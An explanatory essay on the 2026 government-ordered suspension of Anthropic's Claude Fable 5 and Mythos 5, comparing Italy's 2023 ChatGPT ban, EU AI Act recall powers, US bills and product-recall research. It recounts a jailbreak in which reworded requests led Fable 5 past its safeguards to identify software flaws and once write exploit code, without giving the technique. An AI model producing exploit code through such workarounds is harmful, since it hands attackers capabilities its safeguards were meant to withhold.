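On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which is better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to keep customers from using those abilities. It passed high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

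Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the directive required it to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, which was the weakness O'Brien and colleagues saw in limits on users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

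The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after a government approval on 26 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main change, a new classifier, which is a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and answers. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed the government, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

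### What the government feared

The government has published little about its reasons. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, the Commerce Department reportedly acted after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The White House then worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underneath, a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given any customer the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

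Amazon's researchers had found a way to word requests that led Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

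Some outside experts took Anthropic's side. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the behaviour normal for any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said that removing the model hurt defenders as well as attackers, and that the usual remedy is to tell the company and let it fix the problem.

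In *AI #173*, the blogger thezvi relays the administration's complaint that Amodei did not take the issue seriously enough. When officials called Amodei, he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. They later said Fable 5 could return only if the problem was fixed, which thezvi thought was impossible without removing much of the model's coding ability. The new classifier suggests that thezvi was too pessimistic, although its false alarms are a milder form of the drawback he predicted.

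Neither Amazon nor the government was a neutral judge. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sold competing models, and analysts disagreed about its motives. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two days after the shutdown, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, wrote that every day proved the department right to have dropped Anthropic. This history is a good reason to want somebody else to check the evidence, though it doesn't show that the danger was invented.

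### Two readings of Anthropic's objection

Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of frontier models.

A critic can read this as resistance. The more customers a model has, the more disruptive a withdrawal would be, but the more people could misuse it. The customer figure is also hard to interpret, because Fable 5 was three days old and The Next Web had described it as available to enterprise customers and paid subscribers. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale on 1 June, so it had more to lose than Fable 5's revenue. On 10 June Amodei had written that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous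 AI models*), but two days later he was arguing against reversing his own company's release.

But a company can support a power to withdraw models without supporting every use of it. Amodei had asked for technical tests and a legal standard, and the directive included neither. In its objection, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It had also accepted some commercial cost for safety before the order came. It required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and said this policy carried "real costs" with those customers.

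By its own standard, Anthropic did not resist. It had said at launch that people would probably find narrow jailbreaks, and it planned to detect and fix them. On balance, the published evidence also supports keeping Fable 5 on sale with a temporary block on the affected requests, because other models offered the same help and nobody had reported any harm. Stronger evidence from the government could change that judgement. If Anthropic offered such a block when officials first called, the government refused a milder correction that would have dealt with most of its concern. If it didn't, the complaint about Amodei's attitude has some force.

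Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such an order could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the eventual outcome (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that the government could impose similar measures again. The prospectus mentions possible "material revenue losses" too, but in connection with the February order and the Defense Department's designation. Reuters gives no sum for the June shutdown.

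The direct loss may have been modest. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's revenue at launch was more than $47 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion in 19 days. If we assume, with invented figures, that Fable 5 would have earned a tenth of that and that half its customers used another Anthropic model in the meantime, the company lost about $120 million. The larger loss may come later. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries and that other developers might hesitate before releasing their next models.

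### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which had acted against Replika eight weeks earlier, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. It also found that ChatGPT could give false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. Ten days before the order, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to others.

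OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, although Altman said he thought the company was following privacy law. On 11 April the authority set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, give them ways to correct or erase false information, and ask users their age. It had to introduce a stronger age check later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
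|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | European data protection law | US export controls |
| Reasons | Published in the order | National security, without published details |
| Who lost access | People in Italy | All customers, in every country |
| Conditions for return | A published list, 12 days after the order | A fix for the reported technique, worked out in private |
| Length | About four weeks | 19 days |

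Italy's process took longer, but OpenAI and the public could see what the company had to do. The authority let the service resume before settling its most serious objection, about the legal basis for training. The suspension mainly pressured OpenAI to make changes it could finish within a month. Some of these were weak, such as an age check that a child could pass by lying.

An order limited to one country is also easy to evade. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of software developers in Italy with that of developers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the order and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. Anthropic's customers could not use such tools to get round a shutdown that applied everywhere.

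### Powers in European law

Italy relied on privacy law because Europe had no law specific to AI. The European Union's AI Act now provides for withdrawal explicitly. Under Article 20, if the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers people, the provider must also inform the authorities. In the Act, "withdrawal" means stopping further supply, while "recall" includes disabling a system that customers already have.

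Article 20 lets the provider judge first whether its product complies, so a firm that resists withdrawal might conclude that it does. National authorities can therefore examine a risky system themselves and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Few companies are exposed to such orders yet, because a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

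Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used Article 93 to remove a model so far.

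The Commission can act only on dangers it knows about. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the legal definition leaves the scope of this duty uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident that occurred in May 2026, and it has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health website. If providers read the duty narrowly, the Commission may have little information to guide its use of a strong power.

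### Powers in American law

The United States has no general law that lets an agency withdraw an AI model because it is unsafe. Some regulators can act on particular products. The road safety agency, for example, can order a recall of cars with dangerous driving software. In the spring of 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to an earlier Mythos model, although the White House had "no specific authority to block model deployment", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that might have worsened an already poor relationship with the government.

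In June the government used export controls instead. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of such controls to keep foreign nationals from frontier models. Export controls suit fears about a foreign government but not most other dangers. If a chatbot were harming American teenagers, an order barring foreigners from it would leave those teenagers with access. State laws do not fill the gap. ARI, a policy group, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, but California's focuses on publishing plans and reporting incidents. ARI also says the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria".

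Two days before the directive, Anthropic had proposed a framework that would give the government formal power to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

On 30 November Amodei went further, writing that the government should be able to block releases, and even training and use inside the company, when a frontier model poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Licensed outside organisations or government agencies would test the models first. thezvi adds that Amodei wants companies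 to stay liable for harm even if they obey the new rules, and states to remain free to regulate more strictly.

Stanton's quotation refers to releases and to internal training and use, whereas in June Amodei had also spoken of reversing a release. The difference may be only in the wording, but a power only to stop launches would let the firm decide whether to withdraw products already on sale, so a law would need to cover both launches and withdrawals. thezvi also doubts that required tests would change much unless failing them had consequences, and he wants Anthropic to explain how the law could ensure that it did.

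A bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would divide the decision among several bodies. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the bill, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to the government at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. No single official could act on a competitor's report alone, but a court might act too slowly when the danger is urgent.

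Other legislators, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed a stricter law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Any bill may face a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate to override. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. He sees signs, though unclear ones, that enough members of both parties might support "kill switches" to override a veto.

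### Lessons from product recalls

Researchers know far more about recalls of physical products than about withdrawals of AI. Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011) studied more than 500 toy recalls in the United States in *Safety Hazard and Time to Recall*. They found that the time between a toy's first sale and its recall was related to whether the company acted before or after someone came to harm, whether the fault lay in design or manufacture, and whether the toy company, a distributor or a retailer issued the recall.

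That measure includes months or years in which nobody may have known about the fault, so a long time to recall does not prove that a company resisted. The seller's role may still matter for AI, because customers can buy Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each of these could stop offering a model before Anthropic did. Amazon's researchers found the disputed jailbreak, but according to published accounts, Amazon took it to Anthropic or the government and did not stop offering the model.

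*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring delay. It covers 4,271 recalls of medical products and measures the time from when the company learned of the defect to when it announced the recall. For the most dangerous defects, companies with women on the board announced a recall 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, a 35% reduction that implies about 52 days instead of 80. Companies with women on the board also recalled more products with minor defects, where managers have more freedom to decide.

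The researchers did not assign directors at random, so companies that appoint women may differ in other ways, such as having better systems for finding faults. A faster recall of a medical device also does not show how the same board would handle a chatbot. The study is still relevant to AI because companies facing the same regulator and similar dangers took very different amounts of time to recall devices. An outside rule therefore leaves a lot of discretion to people inside the company unless it sets a deadline.

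Companies also fear being the first to issue a recall. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, found that most recalls by large carmakers came in clusters, with one company's recall soon followed by its competitors'. The first company's share price fell more than those of the companies that followed. AI firms may have the same reason to wait for one another, and a rule for the whole industry could remove it. The June order could not, because it applied to one company and left its competitors free to serve that company's customers.

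### When a product can return in minutes

Unlike a toy company, a firm that hosts its model can undo a recall in minutes. A mistaken suspension is therefore less damaging, so a short one should require less evidence.

Suppose that leaving a dangerous product in use for two more weeks would cause harm worth 500. If a physical recall costs 200, it is worthwhile only when the chance that the product is dangerous exceeds 40%. If suspending software for the same two weeks costs 30, it is worthwhile when that chance exceeds 6%. The gap between the two thresholds narrows as the suspension continues and customers leave for competitors.

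Fable 5 also shows that withdrawing a model can be much quicker than restoring it. Anthropic turned the model off within hours, but it took over two weeks to examine Amazon's report, train a classifier and satisfy the government. Restoring a model will be slow whenever nobody has agreed in advance what would count as a repair. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun to draft a scale that could help. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two but might score higher on the third, since rewording a request takes little skill.

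A short suspension does little harm, so a law could allow one without giving officials unlimited discretion. An agency might be able to suspend a model for three days on its own authority, after which it would have to give the company written evidence and a test the model must pass to return to service. After two weeks, the order would lapse unless a court renewed it, so officials would have to justify an extension, as executives would if their permission to sell a feature expired. Where publishing the evidence would help attackers, the judge and independent evaluators could examine it in private.
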